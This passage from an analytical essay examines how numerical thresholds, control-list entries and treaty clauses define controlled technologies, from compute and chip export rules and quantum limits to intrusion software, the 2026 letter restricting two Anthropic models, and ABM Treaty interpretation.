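The replacement, Adjusted Peak Performance, counts only calculations on 64-bit numbers. It multiplies each processor's peak speed by 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for all others, then adds up the results in weighted teraflops (trillions of operations per second). States set the control level at 0.75 weighted teraflops. A vector machine reached that level at a peak speed of about 0.83 teraflops and an ordinary cluster at 2.5, so the control was three times as strict for vector machines, which mattered more.

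The weights were a clear improvement, and the formula was easier to calculate. But the Bureau chose the threshold partly based on what it could control. It noted that Chinese clusters already ranked among the 500 fastest computers in the world, and it set the threshold high enough that the controls would not cover such systems.

### AI chips: the A800, the H800 and the rules since

BIS removed short-number arithmetic from its formula in 2006, but that arithmetic later became what it most wanted to control. AI developers train their models mainly on 16-bit and 8-bit numbers, which Adjusted Peak Performance ignores. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (October 2022) therefore added a separate entry for AI chips, aimed chiefly at China.

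The entry covered a chip only if its processing speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it worked on, reached 4,800. The chip also had to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, according to Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor and Supercomputer related Export Controls*. The second condition made technical sense because developers train large models on thousands of chips at once, and slow links leave chips idle while they wait for data.

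The rules now call the speed measure Total Processing Performance (TPP) and calculate it as follows:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak speed in trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, and the 2 in the formula counts these as two operations. Nvidia's H100 performs about 495 trillion a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 495 × 16 = 15,840, or 3.3 times the limit of 4,800. On 8-bit numbers it works twice as fast but has the same TPP, so a maker gains nothing by quoting the speed for shorter numbers.

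Nvidia's older A100 scored 4,992 and linked to other chips at exactly 600 gigabytes per second. The Bureau had evidently set both thresholds just low enough to cover it. Within weeks Nvidia was selling Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with its links slowed to 400 so that it needed no licence. In 2023 it added the H800, a version of the H100 with slower links that also needed no licence.

| Nvidia chip | TPP | Link speed (GB/s) | October 2022 conditions | October 2023 conditions |
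|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Covered | Covered |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | Not covered | Covered |
| H100 | 15,840 | 900 | Covered | Covered |
| H800 | 15,840 | 400 | Not covered | Covered |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | Not covered | Not covered |

The H800's slower links were a modest handicap. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s, and its engineers wrote software to work around the slower links. V3 was competitive with leading American models of the time.

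The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) corrected the entry in October 2023 and removed link speed from it. According to Akin Gump's *Commerce Imposes Significant New Controls on Advanced Semiconductors*, a chip is now covered if its TPP reaches 4,800, or if its TPP reaches 1,600 and its "performance density" reaches 5.92. Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Baker McKenzie, a law firm, explains that the Bureau wanted to stop makers from selling several small chips that together match the power of one restricted chip. If Nvidia cut an H100 into four equal parts, each would have a TPP of 3,960, below the main limit, but its density would still be about 19, so it would be covered.

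The Bureau also added a lower tier for chips with less processing power or density. Its reason, quoted in Export Compliance Daily, was that some chips below the 2022 line were "still useful for training advanced AI with military applications". The lower tier starts at a TPP of 2,400 with a density of 1.6, or at 1,600 with a density of 3.2. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a TPP of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9, just under both lines. It also had faster memory than the H100, which matters because a chip answering users' questions with a finished model often spends more time waiting for memory than calculating. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence anyway, then relented that summer.

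In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set a second, higher threshold. Chips above the 2023 limits still need a licence for China, but if their total processing performance (TPP) is below 21,000 and their memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second, officials consider each application on its merits instead of presuming refusal. The rule names the Nvidia H200 and the AMD MI325X as examples. *BIS Reverses Course*, a post on the company blog of Introl, gives the H200 a TPP of 15,832 and the MI325X a TPP of 20,800. The TPP threshold is one per cent above the faster chip's figure, so it looks as though it was set to fit two products that the government had decided to let companies sell, rather than to estimate danger. Shipments of each chip to China may not exceed half of its American sales, and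 an independent laboratory in the United States must test a sample of each shipment.

The licence requirement also depends on who controls the buyer. The Bureau's guidance of 31 May 2026 confirmed that it applies to Chinese companies' subsidiaries in other countries (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026). A Chinese company could still rent chips that somebody else owned.

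The third change, in force since 19 November 2026, deals with renting. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12,000,000 TPP in total, or about 760 H100s, a little over a third of the cluster that DeepSeek used for V3.

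A threshold on the total is harder to design around than a threshold on each chip, because weaker chips still count towards it. The obvious way to evade it is to rent a little computing power from each of several data centres, so the rule adds together "linked data centers", which share work over a network. This should work fairly well for training, since sites that train one model together have to be linked. But a company that only wants to run a finished model can split the work among unconnected sites and stay under the threshold at each. The Bureau exempted the recommendation systems of online shops and social media because it judged that they do not pose the same threat, so this rule also includes a purpose test.

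The November rule also shows how much a numerical limit depends on who measures the chip. Chip factories build to their customers' designs and may not know how fast a finished product will be. In 2024 investigators found a part made by the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC inside Huawei's Ascend 910B, a restricted AI chip. The rules already presumed that certain advanced chips were restricted data centre chips unless someone showed otherwise, and the November rule gives designers in China and other listed countries fewer ways to do so. According to *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* (Morales, 2026), TSMC has reportedly stopped some deliveries as a result. The presumption covers manufacturing processes that are ten years old, and Morales reports that this threatens chips for phones, televisions and cars. The makers now have to prove that their chips fall below 4,800, although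 none of these chips comes near it.

### Quantum computers: a grid that no machine met

A large quantum computer could break much of the encryption that protects the internet. Several governments restricted exports of quantum computers in 2024, when no such machine was close. Tom's Hardware's *Mysterious quantum computing restrictions spread across multiple nations* reported that Britain, France, Spain, the Netherlands and Canada did so in identical terms. The United States followed on 6 September, according to the American Institute of Physics.

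The controls start at 34 qubits, the quantum counterpart of bits, and depend on both the number of working qubits and the error rate, which is the share of basic two-qubit operations that go wrong. Machines with more qubits are covered at higher error rates.

| Qubits | Covered if the error rate is at or below | Nearest public machines when states wrote the limits |
|---|---|---|
| 34 to 99 | 0.01% | Quantinuum H2, 56 qubits, about 0.1% |
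| 100 to 199 | 0.1% | IBM Heron, 133 qubits, several times the limit |
| 200 to 349 | 0.2% | A Harvard array of 280 atoms, about 0.5% |
| 350 to 499 | 0.3% | IBM Osprey, 433 qubits, above the limit |
| 500 to 699 | 0.4% | None |
| 700 to 1,099 | 0.5% | None |
| 1,100 to 1,999 | 0.6% | IBM Condor, 1,121 qubits, above the limit |
| 2,000 or more | Any rate | None |

No publicly known machine met the criteria in any row. Small machines with enough qubits existed, but they made about ten times too many errors. Slashdot's *UK Imposes Mysterious Ban On Quantum Computer Exports*, which summarises a report in *New Scientist*, is therefore right only about the qubit counts when it describes the British limits as covering small existing machines of no practical use. The limits do not cover quantum annealers, a simpler type that one company already sold with more than 5,000 qubits.

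*Multiple Nations Enact Mysterious Export Controls On Quantum Computers*, by Matt Sparkes, describes secret international discussions and governments' refusal to disclose the scientific rationale for the figures. A British spokesperson said that scientific analyses supported the limits, but would not say who had carried them out. The article quotes Christopher Monroe, a physicist who co-founded the quantum computer company IonQ: "I have no idea who determined the logic behind these numbers". He guessed that the states wanted to restrict machines too advanced for an ordinary computer to simulate. He thought this a fallacy, since a machine that nobody can simulate may still be useless, and he expected the limits to stifle research.

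The simulation theory only loosely explains the number 34. A full simulation of 34 qubits needs about 275 gigabytes of memory, which one large server can hold, and each further qubit doubles that. Low error rates make a machine harder to simulate with shortcuts, which may be why the strictest error limit applies to the smallest machines. But without the analysis behind the figures, outsiders can only guess at the reasons and cannot tell whether a figure needs changing.

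The grid does not cover two later machines, Google's Willow and Quantinuum's Helios. In December 2024 Google showed on the 105-qubit Willow chip that adding qubits could reduce errors in stored information, a step that any code-breaking machine will need. Willow's error rate was about 0.33 per cent, more than three times the limit for its size. Helios, launched in November 2025, has 98 qubits and an error rate of about 0.08 per cent, and would have been covered if it had two more qubits. That may well be a coincidence, but a company planning its next machine now has a reason to check its qubit count against the thresholds.

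### What makes a number last

The MTCR threshold has lasted almost forty years, while the limits on computer sales to Tier 3 countries changed four times between August 1999 and January 2001. Much of the difference comes from how closely each number is tied to the harm. A crude nuclear warhead weighs as much as it did in 1987, and better consumer goods will not change that. Computing speed has many uses besides weapons design, and officials had not worked out how much a weapons designer needed.

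Even a threshold closely tied to a harm can become outdated, because better methods may reduce the resources needed to cause that harm. In 2019 Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated that breaking the widely used RSA-2048 encryption would take 20 million error-prone qubits. In 2025 Gidney used better methods to lower his estimate to under one million, assuming the same hardware error rate. If governments had set a threshold just under the first figure, it would have allowed machines large enough to break RSA-2048 by the 2025 estimate.

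A second condition makes a numerical definition more precise, but its effect depends heavily on whether "and" or "or" joins it to the first, as with the three adjectives in ENMOD. The 2022 chip rule joined its conditions with "and", so Nvidia had to fall short on only one, and it chose the one its customers would miss least. The 2023 rule added density as an alternative test, so a designer now has to stay below both thresholds. "And" is still better when the main danger is covering too much. For example, the qubit count alone would have covered research machines that threaten nobody.

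Regular review also helps, provided that someone can act on it. The Bureau can rewrite its own rules, yet it took a year to close the gap that let Nvidia sell the A800 and H800 to China. In the 1990s Congress made the President wait 180 days after reporting to it before raising the level at which exporters had to notify the government. The MTCR's figures can change only if 35 governments agree, and they have no fixed date for review, which left the United States to reinterpret them alone. A review date would have given the other members a chance to negotiate a new threshold for drones.

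Officials who revise a number also have to update every related figure. American officials raised the main control level for computers several times but overlooked a related figure of 500 MTOPS elsewhere in the same regulations until 2006. Officials also have to consider what the number is for. The Clinton administration's reviews focused mostly on what was on sale. Before the formula changed in 2006, the Departments of Defense and Energy ran benchmark tests and looked at what the government used its fastest computers to do.

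## Definition by list: export controls and catch-all clauses

The thresholds for chips and quantum computers are single entries in much longer control lists. Most industrial countries copy their lists largely from the Wassenaar Arrangement, set up in 1996 to succeed the committee that had run the West's Cold War embargo. Its 42 members include Russia and Ukraine but not China. They keep one list of weapons and one of dual-use items, meaning civilian goods with military uses. They change either list only by consensus, usually at a meeting in Vienna each December. Each government then enacts the changes in its own law and decides which exports to license.

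### What an entry contains

The dual-use list has nine categories, such as electronics and computers. Each category has separate sections for equipment, production gear, materials, software and "technology", which here means the know-how to develop, make or use something.

| Part | What it does | In the encryption entry |
|---|---|---|
| Item | Names a kind of product | Equipment that uses cryptography to keep data confidential |
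| Parameter | Sets a technical level | A symmetric key longer than 56 bits |
| Note | Releases a class of products | Retail products that buyers can install themselves and whose encryption they cannot easily alter |
| Exclusion | Releases a named use | Equipment "specially designed and limited" for banking |

In 1998, members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed to control encryption that uses symmetric keys longer than 56 bits. Phones and web browsers now use keys of at least 128 bits, so the threshold covers practically everything that encrypts data. The entry still works because its note on retail products exempts most of what the threshold covers.

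### "Specially designed"

The exclusion for banking equipment depends on the words "specially designed", which appear throughout the list and which Wassenaar's members have never defined. The Missile Technology Control Regime, by contrast, defines a part as specially designed for a missile only if it has no other function or use. A manufacturer can escape that definition by finding a second use for the part, as with the French reading of "specifically" in the laser talks. A loose reading, though, would cover every bolt that a company cuts to fit a fighter jet.

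The Bureau of Industry and Security tried to settle what "specially designed" means for American exporters in a 2013 rule that lawyers call "catch and release". The first step covers an item if its development gave it properties "peculiarly responsible" for the performance described in the control list entry. It also covers any part or software for use with a listed item. The second step releases several groups, including fasteners of any shape, parts equivalent to those in an uncontrolled product already in production, and parts that their makers developed for both controlled and uncontrolled products. A valve that a firm developed for both bombers and airliners therefore falls outside the definition.

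Some of the releases depend on what the developer knew at the time, which the exporter has to show with documents from that period. A firm with good records can classify its own products, which is an improvement over leaving the two words undefined. But the rule applies only to items under American jurisdiction, so other members may interpret the same entry differently.

### Writing entries without Russia

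Wassenaar decides by consensus, so any member can block a change. Since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Wassenaar has agreed on fewer changes, and Western delegations have had reason not to discuss sensitive technology in front of a Russian one. Several governments have instead agreed on wording among themselves and enacted it nationally, as they did for quantum computers in 2024. That September the United States let exporters ship the newly controlled items without a licence to countries with equivalent controls, which gave allies a commercial reason to copy the American text. In 2025 the European Union added items to its common list that Wassenaar had been unable to adopt.

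These smaller groups work faster, and most of the leading suppliers belong to them. They also explain their decisions less, as with the unexplained qubit thresholds. Suppliers outside these groups have no say in the wording and little reason to follow it.

### Intrusion software: defining a capability by what it does

After the Arab uprisings of 2011, researchers and journalists found that European companies had sold surveillance software to repressive governments. Wassenaar's members responded in December 2013 with an entry on "intrusion software". Intrusiveness has no numerical measure, so they defined the software by what it does. It must be specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools, or to defeat a device's protective countermeasures. It must also either extract or alter data, or change "the standard execution path of a program" so that the device runs instructions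 from outside.

The members controlled the systems and software for generating, operating, delivering or communicating with intrusion software, and the technology for developing it. They did not control intrusion software itself, partly because that would have made a traveller with an infected laptop an exporter.

Even so, the wording covered ordinary security research. A researcher who finds a flaw in a web browser usually proves it by writing an exploit, a short program that makes the browser run the researcher's own instructions. A working exploit has to defeat the defences that modern browsers have against this, so it meets the definition. The entry also covered the tools that companies use to generate and deliver exploits when testing their own networks. An explanation of how an exploit works could count as technology for developing one, so a researcher might need a licence to report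 a flaw to a foreign manufacturer. Publishing the same details needed no licence, because the list does not cover information in the public domain.

In May 2015 the Bureau published a draft rule to put the entry into American law. It would have required a licence for every destination except Canada and treated "proprietary research on the vulnerabilities and exploitation of computers" as controlled technology. It also set a policy of presumptive denial for products with exploits for zero-days, flaws the manufacturer does not yet know about. American rules already treated giving controlled technology to a foreign colleague as an export, so the draft could have restricted an engineer from discussing such research with a foreign colleague in the same office without a licence.

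The Bureau received more than 250 comments, most of them hostile. Google said it would need thousands of licences, perhaps tens of thousands. That autumn HP withdrew from sponsoring a phone-hacking contest in Tokyo, citing the legal difficulty of moving exploits between Wassenaar countries.

Defenders of the entry blamed the American draft for the protest, because many other members had already enacted the entry with much less. The draft was unusually strict, but it was only partly at fault. HP was worried about a contest in Japan, and no version of the 2013 text distinguished an exploit that a researcher sends for repair from one that a spyware company sells.

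The Bureau shelved its draft, and the United States reopened the wording in Vienna with outside security researchers in its delegation. Members agreed on little in 2016, but in December 2017 they exempted "vulnerability disclosure" and "cyber incident response" from the control on technology. They also narrowed "operation" and "communication with" to "command and control", and exempted tools limited to updating software with the owner's permission.

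The first two exemptions depend on purpose. An exploit needs no licence if its author sends it to whoever is responsible for fixing the flaw, but the same details may need one if they go to a spyware company. The drafters had defined a capability by its function, then found that attackers' and defenders' tools share that function. Correcting this took four years, and the United States did not put the entry into force until March 2022, with a broad exception for most destinations.

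The entry covered its main target, commercial spyware, but it did not necessarily stop the trade, because a listed item only needs a licence. Italy gave the spyware company Hacking Team a general licence and withdrew it only in 2016. Israel, which follows the Wassenaar lists without being a member, approved sales of NSO Group's Pegasus to governments that used it against journalists.

### Catch-all clauses and "is informed" letters

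A buyer who knows the list can order goods just below its parameters. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq's weapons programmes had bought many such goods. Governments responded by adding or strengthening catch-all clauses, which cover unlisted goods when the exporter knows of a forbidden use, such as a nuclear programme, or when the government tells the exporter of one.

A catch-all clause tests purpose, as the Biological Weapons Convention does, but with the opposite presumption. The Convention bars a state from holding an agent unless the state can justify it, while a catch-all clause lets an exporter sell an unlisted machine tool unless somebody knows of a bad use. The test also depends on the buyer's purpose, which the seller may be unable to discover and may have reason not to ask about. American rules therefore count awareness of a "high probability" of such a use as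 knowledge.

The "is informed" letter covers sellers who really do not know that there is a problem with a buyer. Officials who have intelligence about the buyer write to the seller, who needs a licence from then on. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that such a letter takes effect immediately, without the published draft and public comments that a regulation normally requires. Italy used the equivalent European power against Hacking Team in late 2014, before the intrusion software entry applied there, and relented after the company lobbied the government.

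The Bureau has also used letters to control products. On 26 August 2022 it told Nvidia that exports to China and Russia of the A100, the H100 and any future chip roughly equal to the A100 in both processing and link speed would need licences. Six weeks later the October 2022 rule turned this into a public threshold. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* describes this as a common sequence, in which private letters come before broader public rules.

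### The entry for model weights

An AI model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who has them and enough computers can run the model. In January 2025 the Bureau created the first list entry for weights, as part of a larger rule on the worldwide distribution of AI chips. The entry covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but excluded published weights and unpublished models less powerful than the best published one. The second exclusion was a clever way to keep the definition current, because the scope would shrink as published models improved, without anyone revising the threshold.

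The entry was never tested in practice. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the whole rule, saying the rule "would have stifled American innovation". Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* notes that the administration promised a replacement without saying what form it would take.

The list therefore had no entry for AI models when officials wanted to restrict one a year later. The entry on intrusion software fits them poorly, even when a model writes excellent exploits, because "specially designed" is hard to apply to a model built to do thousands of other things. A control on weights would not have addressed the officials' concern either, because a customer who uses a model over the internet never receives its weights.

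### Two named models

On 9 June 2026 the AI company Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5, a model with strong hacking abilities that it offered only to selected organisations, and Claude Fable 5, a public version with more safeguards. On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company an "is informed" letter. It required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, could have access to either model anywhere in the world. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not sort its customers by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone.

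Lutnick relied on two powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is a catch-all clause in the export regulations for items that might reach the military intelligence services of China, Russia and certain other countries.

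Lutnick's letter did not define the kind of model it was meant to control. As Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out, it named two products and did not explain which military intelligence uses they made possible. In effect, its scope was a list of two products that would not have covered a renamed successor. The catch-all clause it cited applies only to certain purposes and certain countries, but Lutnick applied the licence requirement to every foreign national, so neither limit narrowed it. A legal technology company with staff in Canada sued after losing access.

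The letter defined the product precisely but the activity much less clearly. Export rules restrict the "release" of technology to a foreigner, and the Harvard essay argues that somebody who types a question and reads the answer has not received the model's technology. Bureau opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 had treated the remote use of software as outside export control, and Mayer Brown notes that Congress was considering a bill to extend the law to remote access. Rozenshtein suggests that a model's answers could themselves be controlled technology if they contain information necessary for developing a listed item, such as a tool for cyberattacks. This theory is more plausible, but it would justify restricting only certain answers, and the letter covered both models entirely.

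Researchers at Amazon had reported a method of bypassing Fable's safeguards, which was apparently the reason for the letter. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the method narrow and said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same software flaws without any bypass. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said that the bypass could produce a working cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. If Anthropic was right, the letter was under-inclusive, because it did not cover equally capable models. Even if Sacks was right that the danger was real, other developers could not tell from the letter how dangerous a model had to be to warrant such a letter.

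Four members of Congress, two from each party, put that question to Lutnick in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026). They asked what criteria the Department had used, whether it had tested every model against the same standard, and what would persuade it to lift the requirement. On 26 June Lutnick exempted a set of approved organisations from the requirement for Mythos. In his letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he credited "significant progress" in talks with the company, which does not amount to a criterion. On 30 June he ended the requirement for both models.

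### Speed and notice

The argument for the letter is that it is fast. Wassenaar's members took four years to fix the definition of intrusion software, and the Bureau took a year to close the gap that Nvidia's A800 had opened. Either delay would be far too long if a model could give any customer a working cyber weapon. Because the letter names the product, its maker also knows which model to withdraw. Lutnick could lift the restriction in eighteen days because he had no regulation to repeal.

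But speed doesn't explain the lack of a standard, because the 2022 letter to Nvidia was just as quick and contained a threshold that the company could apply to its next chip. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau, told a congressional hearing in July that the 2026 decision rested on the government's own assessment of the risks. According to S&P Global (2026), he also said that other departments do not necessarily review such letters as they do licence applications. Fewer people may therefore check a letter that stops a product worldwide than an application for a single sale.

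The lack of a standard matters more when the company is already in a dispute with the government. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier that year after the company tried to limit military uses of its models. Nobody has shown that the dispute caused the June letter, but a published threshold would have made the suspicion that it did much easier to dismiss.

The letter also changed how companies understood a supposedly voluntary arrangement. Ten days earlier, an executive order had invited developers of "covered frontier models" to give the government access up to 30 days before release, and expressly disclaimed any licensing requirement. Two weeks after the letter, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group at the government's request. Kessler told the July hearing that companies now knew the Bureau had "tools at our disposal". In August, the Center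 for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* called the result voluntary "in name only", which seems a fair description of how a developer would see it. The framework was reportedly complete by then, but the government did not publish it, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed which models it covers as a question still unanswered in October.

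Some of the evidence behind a definition may have to stay secret, because publishing a test of hacking ability would help attackers and let developers train their models to pass it. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* proposes keeping the tests classified but publishing a screen, based on computing power or capability, so that developers at least know whether the government will review their model.

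American law also has a faster way to publish an entry, a temporary category in the Bureau's control list known as 0Y521. Mayer Brown suggests that the Bureau use this category to set out the technical parameters that worry it. An entry lasts a year unless the Bureau renews it, which it can do only if the United States has proposed the control to its partners abroad. In January 2020 the Bureau used the category for software that trains neural networks to analyse satellite and aerial images. The entry listed the features software must have to be controlled, so a company could check its product against the list before exporting.

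## Clauses about future inventions, and ways to change a definition

The United States can add an entry to its own control list at any time, but the parties to a treaty normally have to agree on every change. Some drafters have therefore tried to provide for future weapons in the original text, either by extending the definition to any later weapon comparable to those already named or by adding a consultation clause. A few treaties, mostly on the environment, let the parties revise the rules by vote.

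### "Comparable in destructive effect"

After the Second World War, the United Nations assigned atomic weapons to one commission and most other arms to another, the Commission for Conventional Armaments. The second commission needed a definition of "weapons of mass destruction" to set the limits of its work. Franklin Lindsay, an American adviser, proposed defining them solely by their effects. According to Time's *Armaments*, his definition would have covered any invention that could cause destruction "on the scale of a plague, a flood, a famine or an earthquake".

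On 12 August 1948 the commission chose an open-ended list. It named atomic explosive weapons, radioactive material weapons, and lethal chemical and biological weapons, then added "any weapons developed in the future which have characteristics comparable in destructive effect" to the atomic bomb or the others. Named weapons are a clearer standard than Lindsay's earthquake, but these differ enormously in destructive effect. An atomic bomb can destroy a city, while radioactive dust scattered over a few streets might kill hardly anyone. A new weapon that matched only the dust would arguably qualify. This was acceptable to the commission because its definition only divided work between two committees.

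The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans nuclear weapons "or any other kinds of weapons of mass destruction" from orbit but does not define weapons of mass destruction, so governments have generally relied on the 1948 formula. On that reading, a laser that burns one missile at a time is allowed in orbit, because its destructive effect is not comparable to an atomic bomb's.

In September 1975 the Soviet Union asked the General Assembly for a general ban on developing new types of mass destruction weapons. Its first draft left the types to be specified in later negotiations. By August 1977 the Soviet Union had adopted a definition close to the 1948 one and added examples: radiological weapons that do not explode, and beams of particles, infrasound or electromagnetic radiation aimed at living things. Western governments replied that a ban on weapons nobody could describe would be impossible to verify,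 and that states should write a separate treaty for each new weapon once it was identified. In December 1977 the Assembly adopted a resolution for each side. The Western-backed resolution, 32/84 B, reaffirmed the 1948 definition, as Tuzmukhamedov notes.

Radiological weapons were an easy test of the Western approach, since the 1948 list already named them and no army seemed to want them. The superpowers agreed on the main elements of a treaty in 1979. Sweden and others then wanted it to cover attacks on nuclear power stations as well, and the talks stalled. Eleven years later, the UN's disarmament yearbook still had a chapter on the subject, *New weapons of mass destruction; radiological weapons* (United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs, 1990). The Western governments were right that the Soviet draft was too vague to check, but their own method requires governments to finish a treaty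 for each weapon, and they could not finish one even for radiological weapons.

### Promises to consult

The oldest consultation clause dates from 1868, when governments meeting in St Petersburg renounced explosive projectiles weighing less than 400 grams. The Russian army had developed a bullet that exploded even in soft targets such as a human body, and did not want anyone to use it. At the end of the declaration, the parties reserved the right to come to a further understanding "whenever a precise proposition shall be drawn up in view of future improvements" in weapons.

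The St Petersburg clause did not require any state to call a meeting, attend one, or hold back a new weapon in the meantime. The Hague declarations of 1899 on gas and on expanding bullets refer to the St Petersburg text as their inspiration, but Russia had to call a new conference to get them adopted. Britain, which was using expanding bullets in India, did not accept the declaration on bullets until 1907.

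The United States and the Soviet Union wrote a much stronger clause into the *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty* (ABM Treaty) of 1972. Each feared that the other might risk striking first if it could shoot down incoming missiles. The treaty therefore limited each side's missile defences to two small areas, which the parties cut to one in 1974.

At the time, missile defences consisted of interceptor rockets, their launchers and radars. Negotiators knew that lasers might one day do the same job, and three passages in the documents are relevant to lasers.

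- Article II covers any "system to counter strategic ballistic missiles" in flight, and describes such systems as "currently consisting of" interceptors, launchers and radars.
- Article V forbids each side to "develop, test, or deploy" systems or components that are "sea-based, air-based, space-based, or mobile land-based".
- Agreed Statement D, in the *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements Regarding the Treaty* (1972), deals with systems "based on other physical principles" whose components could replace the three known ones. If these "are created in the future", limits on them "would be subject to discussion" in a joint commission, and then to agreement as treaty amendments.

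Statement D differs from the 1868 clause in what happens if the talks fail. Article III bans every deployment that it does not expressly allow, and it allows only interceptors, launchers and radars. The State Department (1972) therefore told President Nixon that the treaty would not permit either side to deploy a new kind of system. A side that wanted a laser defence had to persuade the other to amend the treaty, so it had the stronger reason to negotiate.

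### Could a laser be tested in space?

In March 1983 President Reagan began the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme on missile defences that included lasers and particle beams in space. On 6 October 1985 his national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, said on television that the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty "approved and authorized" testing and developing systems that used new physical concepts, and ruled out only deployment. The State Department's legal adviser, Abraham Sofaer, had just completed a study supporting this "broad" reading. The two readings disagree about the meaning of Article II, and their other differences follow from that.

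| Question | Broad reading | Narrow reading |
|---|---|---|
| What does Article II define? | Systems made of the three listed components | Any system that does the job, with the list as examples from 1972 |
| What does Article V ban? | Interceptors, launchers and radars that move or orbit | Anything that moves or orbits and does the job, lasers included |
| What does Statement D add? | The only rule on new technologies, which permits "creating" them | A supplement to Article III on fixed sites |
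| May a state test a laser in space? | Yes, but it needs agreement to deploy one | No |

The best argument for the broad reading is that the narrow one makes Statement D redundant. If Article II already covers lasers, Article III already forbids states to deploy them, and there was no reason to negotiate a further statement. Republican staff of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee made this argument in a report whose findings McConnell (1987), in *ABM Treaty Interpretation*, put into the Congressional Record. The staff also noted that the second paragraph of Article V bans launchers that reload rapidly but doesn't mention lasers, which can fire continuously, and inferred that the drafters were not thinking of lasers at all. Both governments also accepted that "create" could include developing and testing.

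Supporters of the narrow reading answered that Statement D still had a use, because it made an implied ban explicit and set a standard for when a new device becomes a component. The device had to be able to replace an interceptor, launcher or radar, not merely help one. The negotiators had also agreed on Statement D before they settled the wording of Article III. The statement's opening words tie it to Article III, which concerns fixed sites on land, where the treaty allowed testing. A state could therefore "create" a laser at a fixed test range on land without violating the ban on space-based systems.

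The text better supports the narrow reading. Under the broad reading, the word "currently" adds almost nothing. It might allow for better rockets and radars, but Article VII already let the parties modernise those. Statement D also calls the future devices "ABM systems", the same term Article V uses.

### The record and the Senate

The negotiating record is less clear. Nixon had ordered his delegation to seek a ban on all mobile defences, whatever the technology, while protecting a secret American programme on fixed lasers. His negotiators therefore could not tell the Soviet side which inventions they wanted to ban. In August 1971 they proposed banning mobile interceptors, launchers, radars and "other devices" that did the same work. The Soviet negotiators asked how a treaty could limit something without specifying it, and offered the general words "ABM systems" and "components" instead.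 On 15 September the American delegate Sidney Graybeal asked whether this meant "any type of present or future components". Viktor Karpov, for the Soviet side, agreed that it did. In December the American diplomat Raymond Garthoff suggested adding the word "currently" to the definition because both sides expected future systems. Soviet diplomats told him that some of their delegation had strongly objected to accepting it.

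The Republican staff stressed that the Soviets accepted "currently" only after the Americans had assured them that limits on future systems would be settled elsewhere. Paul Nitze, who had helped negotiate the treaty and now advised Reagan, also had doubts. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1987), he told John Rhinelander, the 1972 delegation's lawyer, that he had found nothing showing clearly that the Soviets had agreed to confine the new systems to fixed sites. The Los Angeles Times' *Interpreting the ABM Treaty* offers a way to reconcile the evidence. The two sides settled mobile systems in September 1971 and argued about fixed lasers until the following April, so Soviet objections from the later talks do not show what Article V meant. Karpov's answer is direct evidence against Nitze's view, though only American notes of it survive.

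The parties' later conduct is better evidence than the drafting history, and the Vienna rules give it more weight. In 1976 American negotiators proposed using "currently" in another arms treaty. Karpov replied that the word suited the ABM Treaty because that treaty had no end date. His reply makes sense only if the word was meant to cover later inventions. In reports to Congress, the American government for years applied the ban on space-based systems to lasers and particle beams. The chief of the Soviet General Staff did the same in *Pravda* in June 1985.

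The dispute then turned to what the Senate, which must approve American treaties by a two-thirds vote, had agreed to in 1972. Senator Sam Nunn, who chaired its Armed Services Committee, reviewed that year's hearings and concluded that they showed "beyond a reasonable doubt" that senators thought they were approving a ban on developing such weapons, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nunn Assails Administration on ABM Policy*. The Republican staff replied that the Senate had attached no interpretation to its consent. In his second study, in May 1987, Sofaer still defended the broad reading but accepted that some of Nixon's officials had implied the narrow one, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Congress Gets Legal Study of ABM Treaty*.

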